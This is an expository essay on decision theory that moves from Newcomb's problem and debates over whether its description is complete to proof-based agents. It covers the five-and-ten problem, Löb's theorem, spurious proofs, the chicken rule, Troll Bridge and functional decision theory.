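A credence can also affect a choice directly. Suppose the short-sighted Beauty must choose between getting three chocolates if the coin landed heads and getting two if it landed tails, and will eat them at once. A halfer expects 1.5 chocolates from the first option and 1 from the second, so she takes the first. A thirder expects 1 and 1.33, so she takes the second. Over many experiments the thirder would eat more chocolate, but this Beauty does not care about the total. To advise her, one would have to say how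 likely it is that the coin landed heads, and so decide whether to reject Elga's premises or Lewis's.

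## Newcomb's problem as an incomplete description

Nozick's story does not explain how the being makes its predictions. If people who take only the opaque box (one-boxers) and people who take both (two-boxers) make different assumptions about this, they are solving different problems, and nobody needs to decide which of them is right about the original story.

Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, is an early statement of this view. As Radford Neal explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only that most of the predictions are right, which leaves open how often they are right about one-boxers. Suppose that 90 people in 100 take both boxes, and the being predicts "both" for everyone. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so even EDT recommends taking both. If the being is instead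 right about 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, EDT values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000. Levi concluded that the solution is indeterminate.

Neal replies that we can stipulate that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. This answers Levi's point, but other critics think the story is still incomplete.

### Fearful and Realist

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the problem's description doesn't specify what the chooser controls. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Benford, a physicist, had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box.

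Let *y* be your choice and *g* the being's prediction. Fearful writes their joint distribution as

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) × P(*g* | *y*).

You set P(*y*), the probability of each choice. The being's accuracy fixes P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each prediction given your choice, and you cannot affect it. Realist writes

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) × P(*g*).

You still set P(*y*), but now the being sets P(*g*), the probability of each prediction, and your choice makes no difference to it.

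Suppose the being is 90 per cent reliable. Let *c* be the probability that you take only the opaque box, and let *m* be Realist's probability that the being predicted this.

| Choice | Prediction | Payoff | Fearful | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | 0.9*c* | *cm* |
| One box | Both | $0 | 0.1*c* | *c*(1 − *m*) |
| Both | One box | $1,001,000 | 0.1(1 − *c*) | (1 − *c*)*m* |
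| Both | Both | $1,000 | 0.9(1 − *c*) | (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*) |

Fearful's expected payoff is 101,000 + 799,000*c*, which is largest when *c* is 1. Realist's is 1,000,000*m* + 1,000(1 − *c*), which is largest when *c* is 0, whatever *m* is. Each has correctly solved the problem as he understands it.

The two sets of assumptions cannot both hold. If you take one box with probability *c*, then on Fearful's assumptions the probability that the being predicted one box is 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*), or 0.1 + 0.8*c*. This rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as *c* goes from 0 to 1, whereas Realist assumed that you could not change it. If Realist is right and you choose by tossing a coin, the being will be right only half the time, whatever it predicts. You have then lowered its accuracy, which Fearful assumed you could not do. Wolpert and Benford prove that if the being is equally accurate about both choices, and better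 than chance, then choice and prediction can be independent only when you are certain to choose one particular option.

The longer version of Wolpert and Benford's paper also tries to merge the two games. If each player has the strategies from both games, some combinations contradict each other. Contradictions also arise if you choose as Realist does while the being fixes its accuracy as Fearful supposes, and the reverse arrangement is Realist's game again. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed". They do not take sides, but hold that the question has a single correct answer once the game is specified.

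*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) similarly concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational given their assumptions. Two-boxers assume that the prediction would have been the same if they had chosen differently, while one-boxers assume that it would have been different.

### Two answers from one distribution

Realist is an unusual two-boxer because Realist treats the choice and the prediction as independent. Independence would mean the being has no skill at predicting, and Neal objects that this discards the defining feature of the problem. A two-boxer can accept that the prediction is strongly correlated with the choice and deny only that the choice affects it.

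Suppose both sides accept Fearful's distribution, and you now think yourself equally likely to choose either way.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Take both | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Evidential and causal theorists accept the same table but use different numbers from it. An evidential theorist uses the probabilities within each row. Given that you take one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. A causal theorist uses the column totals, which give a probability of 0.5 that the million is there whatever you do, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

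Wolpert and Benford also point out that their analysis doesn't depend on when the prediction happens. The being could watch your choice through an unreliable camera and fill the box afterwards, and Fearful and Realist would still disagree in the same way. But CDT would then recommend taking only the opaque box, because your choice would affect what went into it. Two-boxers argue from the fact that the box's contents are already fixed, so an analysis that treats the two cases alike leaves out their reason for taking both boxes.

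### What a complete description needs

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, doubt that anyone could complete the description. To face Newcomb's problem, you must believe that the being has predicted how many boxes you will take in your circumstances. But those circumstances include this very belief, so spelling out what you believe requires describing the belief again, and so on without end. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

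They consider the objection that the puzzle needs only a few conditional probabilities, such as a high probability of getting the million given that you take one box. They reply that this probability is undefined if you are certain that you won't take one box. They argue that a rational person will be certain of this unless she already accepts the conditional probabilities, so the regress returns.

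This regress seems harmless. "What you will do in this room at noon" identifies a choice without describing any of your beliefs, and the being can make a prediction about it. Someone who has not yet worked out which choice is rational can also give each choice some probability.

Neal thinks a complete description is possible and lists 13 conditions for it. Many are unsurprising, such as that the being is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, that the participant has ample time to think after it fills the boxes, and that she cares only about the money from this one choice. The most demanding condition is that, given her choice, nothing else she knows should change her probability that the being predicted it correctly.

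Neal shows how easily a story can break this condition. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle called Cassandra is right 99 per cent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. According to both EDT and CDT, she should then take the $1,000.

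The being's method can also change what CDT recommends. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that a reliable predictor may have to run a simulation of you detailed enough to be another copy of you. You could then be the simulation while you are deciding, in which case your choice would causally affect the prediction. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 chance that you are the simulation, and you care about what the real participant wins. Taking one box instead of both gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are not, so CDT favours one box by an expected $499,500. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require such a simulation, and that CDT is right to recommend one box in that case.

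The original story leaves out details that matter. A one-boxer who imagines the predictor using a simulation and a two-boxer who imagines it using a psychological questionnaire may not really disagree. But the incompleteness view also implies that the dispute should end once the description is complete.

### A case with nothing left out

Neal describes a predictor that needs no exotic technology. It groups people by something they are unlikely to know about themselves, such as a gene variant or brain volume, and finds out beforehand how often each group takes one box. In his example, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do.

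The predictor puts the million in the box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. Its predictions are then correct for about 77 per cent of one-boxers and of two-boxers alike. The results for 1,000 people would be roughly as follows.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| People who take both | 760 | 90 | 850 |
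| Share with the million in the box | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

Suppose a participant knows all of this except which group she is in. A person's group affects both her choice and the prediction, but neither affects the other. The description of the mechanism is complete, yet the two theories still disagree.

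EDT recommends taking one box. About 73 per cent of one-boxers belong to the smaller group, compared with 11 per cent of two-boxers, so taking one box is good evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent's group is already settled and two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in each group.

Neither of Wolpert and Benford's games fits this case. Choice and prediction are correlated, which Realist denied. The predictor's accuracy also depends on how people choose, whereas Fearful assumed it was fixed. If everyone switched to one box, the predictor would be right about only 31 per cent of them. Wolpert and Benford considered only two variables, the choice and the prediction, so their analysis left out any common cause of both.

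Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes here, and hopes that a concrete description will make this clear to everyone. But a two-boxer and a one-boxer can both understand the case and still disagree. The two-boxer can argue that if the participant learned her group, taking both would be rational even according to EDT, whichever group it was. It seems strange that not knowing her group should give her a reason to leave $1,000 behind. The one-boxer can reply that she doesn't know her group, and that participants who take one box win more than three times as much on average as those who take both.

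An evidential theorist might try to avoid the conflict by supposing that belonging to the smaller group affects people's choices only by making them feel inclined to take one box. A participant who notices her own inclination then already has all the evidence about her group that her choice could provide, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Neal reports that Arif Ahmed made this argument about an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. In that experiment, 65 per cent took one box.

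Neal's condition about the participant's knowledge excludes such cases, and he sees little reason to think the people in the experiment believed the program relied on inclinations. If the argument worked for every realistic predictor, EDT and CDT would agree in all realistic cases because of what people know about themselves. That would not show that one-boxers and two-boxers had been solving different problems.

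### What counts as doing better

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) argues that a complete causal model is not enough to rank decision theories unless one also states what it means for a theory to perform well. His model of Newcomb's problem represents each variable as a function of its causes. The act and the prediction do not affect each other, but the predictor may be able to detect which decision theory the agent follows, for example from eye movements or neural activity. In this model, agents who follow EDT take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, and agents who follow CDT take both.

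Sjölander's measure of performance is the average payoff if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the being would be to predict "both" if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. With Nozick's sums of money, CDT's advantage is

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ.

CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor cannot detect the theory at all, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. If it detects the theory well enough for Δ to be 0.8, EDT wins by $799,000.

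In Neal's example, teaching people a decision theory would not change their genes. If the predictor kept to its existing rule, 31.1 per cent of people would find the million dollars, whatever theory they had learned. People would win about $311,000 on average if everyone took one box and about $312,000 if everyone took both, so CDT does better by this measure.

An evidential theorist can reject the measure because it concerns what would happen if somebody intervened to change how people choose. Nobody has intervened on this participant, so her choice is still evidence of which group she is in. A causal theorist may object to the measure when Δ is large, because the best theory to learn before meeting the predictor might not be the best guide once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

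Both sides can therefore accept the same causal model and still disagree about whether evidential or causal dependence should guide a choice. Under a third option, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular output.

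## How the five-and-ten problem arises, and why its first repair fails

There is no generally accepted theory of logical counterfactuals, such as what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output. But mathematicians understand provability very well, so an agent could interpret "if I took the $10, I would get $10" as "there is a proof that if my program outputs 10, I get $10". The five-and-ten problem had looked like a play on words, but with this interpretation one can prove that some reasonable-looking agents take the $5.

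### An agent that searches for proofs

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs can be encoded as numbers, PA can prove statements about what a program outputs. A program can also contain a full description of its own code, through a trick called quining, so an agent can search for proofs about itself.

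Let A be the agent's output and U the utility it receives. For each act *a*, the agent searches for a proof that if A = *a*, then U = *u* (written A = *a* → U = *u*), for some value *u*. It then takes the act with the highest *u*.

Such agents do well on some hard problems. In Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent faces Newcomb's problem written as a short program, which puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent's code outputs "one box" and then pays the agent according to that same output. From this program alone, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a similar agent that cooperates with an identical copy of itself. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies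 are, because a proof about its own output also applies to any program that provably gives the same output.

Both of these agents include a safeguard, because without one a theorem of the logician Martin Löb can lead them astray.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P mean "PA proves P". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a whole branch of logic concerned with what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs. Löb's theorem belongs to it:

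□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves outright. This is surprising because PA's proofs are reliable, so one might expect it to prove the implication for every P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

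Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P, and suppose for the moment that L is provable. PA then also proves that L is provable, and so it proves P. Since P is provable, P is true by □P → P. This establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

### The spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a simple agent that falls into the trap. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

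(A = 5 → U = *x*) and (A = 10 → U = *y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It receives whatever it takes.

The search can succeed, even though one would expect it to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". We can argue as follows in PA.

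1. Suppose P is provable.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*. So A = 5.
3. The agent receives what it takes, so U = 5. Therefore A = 5 → U = 5 is true.
4. A = 10 is false, and a conditional with a false first half is true. Therefore A = 10 → U = 0 is true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.
6. This shows that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

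The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion, that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, which follows directly from how the agent is paid. The two statements don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true.

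The agent's reasoning is therefore logically valid, but it mistakenly uses the "if" of logic to judge what its options are worth. Thinking for longer will not help, because believing that the $10 is worthless leads the agent to leave it, and leaving it makes the belief true. Demski and Garrabrant compare a person who knows she will take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5. She may come up with something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because she still ranks the $5 lower. The formal agent's absurd belief is harmful because it is about the better option.

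Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain it won't take the $10, it gives A = 10 a probability of 0, so the conditional probability of any result given A = 10 is 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the conditional probability is defined but may not be sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out terribly, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things, so it keeps going left for a bad reason.

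The problem arises when an agent has to compare options. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that an agent is safe if it only has to prove that one act is good enough, for instance that it yields at least $7, and then takes that act. Because the agent takes the act, the "if" part of the conditional it relies on is true, so the conditional cannot be true merely by default. But an agent is vulnerable again if it keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better, because it must work out what the fallback would have yielded. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works this way, with the $10 as its fallback.

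### When the order of the search matters

That agent treats its options differently, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that treats them more evenly. For each act, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves the act would yield. It then takes the act with the higher stored utility, and we assume it takes the $10 if there is a tie. For simplicity, the agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether PA proves a given statement.

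Suppose the first utility it checks for the $5 is 5, and the first it checks for the $10 is 0.

1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, and the agent checks this first, so it stores 5 for the $5.
2. Suppose A = 5 is provable. Then it is also provable that A is not 10.
3. A = 10 → U = 0 is therefore provable, because its first half is provably false.
4. The agent checks 0 first for the $10, so it stores 0 and never gets as far as checking 10.
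5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
6. So if A = 5 is provable, then A = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

The false first half makes the conditional provable, and the order of the search ensures that the agent uses it. If the agent had checked the value 10 first for taking the $10, it would have stored 10 and the argument would have failed. If the order made no difference, one could prove A = 10 in the same way as A = 5, and PA would be inconsistent.

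Benson-Tilsen proves a general theorem which implies that such an agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it checks for the $10 is less than both 5 and the first utility it checks for the $5.

| First utility checked for the $5 | First utility checked for the $10 | Act taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 10 | $10 |

When both searches start at 0, the agent gets the right answer only because it breaks ties in favour of the $10. If it broke them the other way, it would take the $5.

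A designer could choose a bad order by accident, because looking for short proofs first seems sensible and works in the simplest version, where the genuine proof that the $10 yields $10 is very short. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a case where the better option pays out only after a long and complicated calculation. A spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one here, because only the genuine proof has to follow the calculation. An agent that starts with the options likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and nobody watching would notice anything wrong.

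### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed the first repair, and Slepnev built it into the agent that solves Newcomb's problem. The agent first checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some act. If so, it takes that act immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose an agent with this rule is choosing between $5 and $10, and PA proves the spurious statement A = 10 → U = 0. Since PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, then, it does not prove the spurious statement, and the agent compares $5 with $10 correctly. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because a proof that A is not 10 no longer leads the agent to take the $5.

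If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general principle that an agent must be willing to defy a hypothetical proof about what it will do. An agent that obeyed every such proof would be easy to exploit. It would be true by design that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it takes the $5, and by Löb's theorem it would then be provable that the agent takes the $5.

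The halting oracle isn't essential. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent searches until it has one proof for each act and notes the length *L* of the longest. It then searches up to a far greater length, such as 10^*L*, for a proof that it won't take some act, and takes that act if it finds such a proof. A spurious proof and a genuine one together yield a proof that the agent won't take the act, so the longer search is meant to catch any spurious proof found in the shorter one.

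The other repair is to look for the highest provable utility. Soares and Fallenstein's agent starts with the best possible outcome, checks whether PA proves that any act leads to it, and takes the first such act it finds. If there is none, it moves on to the next best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10. If PA proved A = 5 → U = 10, the agent might take the $5 on that basis and receive $5, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove this, and the agent finds the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields $10. A spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing would do no harm, because the agent stops before it looks for one.

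This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule, since any act the agent provably won't take appears to lead to the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting from the top for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best choice for this class of agents, whatever the acts are worth.

But both repairs work by preventing the agent from predicting itself, and neither explains what makes a counterfactual genuine. Slepnev admits that nobody can say exactly what distinguishes a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. The gap becomes clear when someone uses the method to judge another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that if it did, it would get 3. If the method checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best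 option. So the repaired agent can choose well for itself without a correct general account of what its other options would have led to.

Benson-Tilsen raises further doubts about the chicken rule. An agent that follows it deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

One could instead change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and it proposes two logics that remain consistent. These may model human belief better, but an agent that relies on proofs in ordinary arithmetic still has to deal with Löb's theorem.

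### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that the repaired agents fail, and Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a river and can either wade or take a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

| What happens | Utility |
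|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so a program that simply crossed would get +10. Suppose instead that the agent looks for a proof that some action yields +10, then tries lower utilities in turn. At each level it checks crossing before not crossing, and if it finds no proof, it stays off the bridge. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

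1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its program lets it do so only if PA proves that crossing yields +10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Either result, combined with P, gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
4. From that proof, PA can also prove "if the agent crosses, then U = +10", since the first half is provably false. PA can verify that it proves this, and it can see from the agent's program that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
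5. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. So, supposing only that P is provable, crossing leads to −10. This means that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent can also prove that not crossing yields 0, so it stays off the bridge. Demski's presentation applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that this is not valid in general. The argument here avoids that problem by dropping the assumption before applying the theorem.

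Demski accepts this agent's decision to stay off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and, by Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove that PA is consistent. He objects to its reasons, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat's original version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, identifies the step that seems wrong. That step goes from the assumption that the agent crosses to the conclusion that its proof search must have succeeded. The search causes the crossing, so this is an inference from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but people don't normally work out the consequences of an act this way. Causal theorists evaluate an act by cutting its links to its causes and considering only its effects,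 but nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for logic.

Demski similarly compares the agent at the bridge to an EDT agent in the medical cases, which avoids a harmless behaviour because it is a sign of disease. The agent at the bridge treats its own act as an observation, and crossing would be evidence that its logic had broken down.

Eisenstat designed the example to refute Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that genuine consequences of an act can be told from spurious ones by their shorter proofs. In Eisenstat's version, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds a proof, within a length limit *n*, that act 1 yields 10. By an argument like the one above, there is a proof that act 1 does not yield 10, and its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Any proof that act 1 yields 10 must be longer than *n*, since otherwise the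 agent would have found it and taken act 1. So the conjecture gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a modified version, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### Agents that can take risks

Demski's second version shows that weighing probabilities is not enough to fix the problem, even though it lets an agent accept a small risk without proving that it is safe.

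The agent gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes. If it gives probability 0 to either crossing or not crossing, it takes that act. This rule is a chicken rule for probabilities, and it also ensures that the agent never divides by zero. Otherwise, the agent takes the act with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0.

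1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It didn't do so for the sake of expected utility, because it accepts the proof and so expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It must therefore have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

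The agent is now certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. The same argument works if the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001 instead of 10. With a possible gain of 10, crossing would then be worthwhile unless the probability of an explosion was above about 99.99999 per cent. Even an agent with 1 per cent confidence in its own logic ought to cross. But the agent doesn't weigh the risks, because the proof makes it certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

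The agent here unrealistically knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but Demski maintains that the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. One reader doubted whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski replied that it does under suitable assumptions, citing Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

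Another idea is to have the agent occasionally cross at random so that it can learn from experience. Demski considers this closely related to the chicken rule, because both force the agent to take actions it would otherwise rule out. The troll now also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, since that is not a good reason to cross either. Suppose again that crossing is provably bad. If the agent crosses, it must be exploring at random or following the chicken rule, so the bridge explodes, and the earlier proof still works.

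Demski reports a stranger result for agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Such an agent may cross one bridge after another, receiving +10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it discovers the proof and stops. Demski does not include the proof of this result.

An agent that learns by trial and error, without logical reasoning, may never learn to cross, because the bridge explodes whenever the agent explores. But if it initially values crossing highly enough, it will cross successfully forever. Demski thinks this agent reacts sensibly to what it experiences. Troll Bridge is disturbing because an agent that reasons logically ends up certain of disaster whatever it believed at first.

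### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

If it is, the chicken rule creates a dilemma, which Demski calls a catch-22. Spurious proofs can make an agent take the $5 if it lacks the rule. But an agent that has the rule would cross the bridge for a bad reason under a certain condition, and the proof at the bridge relies on that condition. Demski thinks spurious proofs are a much more common danger, so dropping the rule without a replacement would do more harm than good.

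One reader thought the agent was being perfectly sane. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would explode.

Demski accepted that this reasoning isn't obviously wrong, and compared it with an example from chess. Suppose a player sees that putting her queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Demski at first thought this was a mistake, but after some discussion he conceded that a player with independent evidence that such moves go badly may reasonably take it into account. Her reasoning would be circular, though, if she thought the move was bad because she would play badly afterwards, and expected to play badly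 only because the move was bad.

He concluded that the agent that needs proofs may be sane by this standard. It never takes unproved risks, so if it crossed, something really would have gone wrong. This defense doesn't apply to the agent that weighs probabilities, because it could cross as a calculated risk and had no reason to think crossing foolish before it found the proof. This seems right, and it makes the version with the tiny loss the more serious challenge.

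A second reader pointed out that somebody who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. The agent's conditional is therefore correct as an observer's prediction, but it is the wrong one to use when deciding. Demski agreed. The spurious proof about the $10 has the same defect, because its conclusion is true of the agent but doesn't help the agent decide.

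Some supporters of proof-based decision theory go further and argue that the agent does control whether PA is consistent. If PA proves that the agent won't do something and the agent does it anyway, PA has proved something false, so on this view the agent may treat PA's consistency as depending on its act. Demski considers this the crux. He does not find the idea itself absurd, but he finds it absurd that the bridge should be certain to collapse essentially because the agent thinks it will. He also points out that agents who think this way do badly.

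Other critics say the troll is unfair. Demski and colleagues themselves hold that a fair problem should not penalize an agent for the details of how it thinks, any more than for being written in C++ instead of Python. A troll whose response depends on the agent's reasons for crossing seems to break this rule.

The charge is weaker than it looks. In the first version, the troll checks only whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, not how the agent reasons. Since PA is consistent, every agent that crosses gets +10. In the version with probabilities, the troll does examine the agent's reasons, but an agent that crossed because it expected to benefit would be safe. In both cases the agent misses out on 10 because of what it believes about the troll, although the troll has done nothing to it. The charge is stronger against the version with random exploration, where the troll actually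 blows up the bridge and gives the agent misleading experience.

Changing the agent's program slightly doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong noted that the first proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski answered that the troll could then treat crossing by default as another dumb reason, and that an agent whose good sense depends on its default setting is worrying anyway. But he rejected a reader's suggestion of a troll that punishes any agent for crossing when there is a proof that crossing is bad. He objected that this begs the question by assuming that proofs are the right guide to what an act would lead to. In his view, a troll is a good test of a theory only if the theory's supporters would agree that the reasons the troll punishes are bad.

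The agent could also stop thinking before it finds the proof. This would work at the bridge, but the agent would need a general way to tell when further thought is harmful. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when most of its other conclusions would still be unreliable.

Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. He doesn't expect anyone to meet such a troll and uses the story to test theories of counterfactuals. Some researchers who study learning agents think they can set such cases aside. If the test is reasonable, agents need a different way to reject spurious proofs. Demski later proposed that agents learn their counterfactuals from experience, even when those counterfactuals conflict with what the agents could prove. Jessica Taylor has suggested ways of choosing without logical counterfactuals.

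## The view that logical counterfactuals are not needed

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies explicitly on logical counterfactuals, so it shows what theorists who want to do without them are trying to avoid.

### What functional decision theory asks for

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. In their view, a rational agent asks which output of this function would have the best results.

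Other things in the world may depend on the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent computes something close to the agent's own function, so its prediction varies with that function's output.

CDT and FDT have the same form but vary different things. Let V be utility, and let F be the output of the agent's decision function given its present beliefs. "Do" means setting a variable to some value, recalculating whatever depends on it and leaving everything else alone. The two theories choose the act *a* that maximises

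- for CDT, E(V | do(Act = *a*))
- for FDT, E(V | do(F = *a*)).

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction does not depend on the physical act, so CDT holds the prediction fixed when it compares the two choices. But the prediction does depend on F. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, supposing that F is "one box" makes the million 99 per cent likely, and supposing "both" makes it 1 per cent likely. FDT therefore gives each choice the same value as EDT does, and recommends taking one box.

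FDT and EDT differ in the medical cases. If a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, EDT advises against smoking even if smoking itself is harmless. FDT allows smoking, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of anyone's decision and would be there whatever the function's output.

Some of FDT's advice is controversial. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million, FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because a predictor who expected you to take both boxes would probably not have put the million there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that agents who reason this way nearly always find the million. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a person who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who predictably refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this advice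 is insane, since the person is already being blackmailed.

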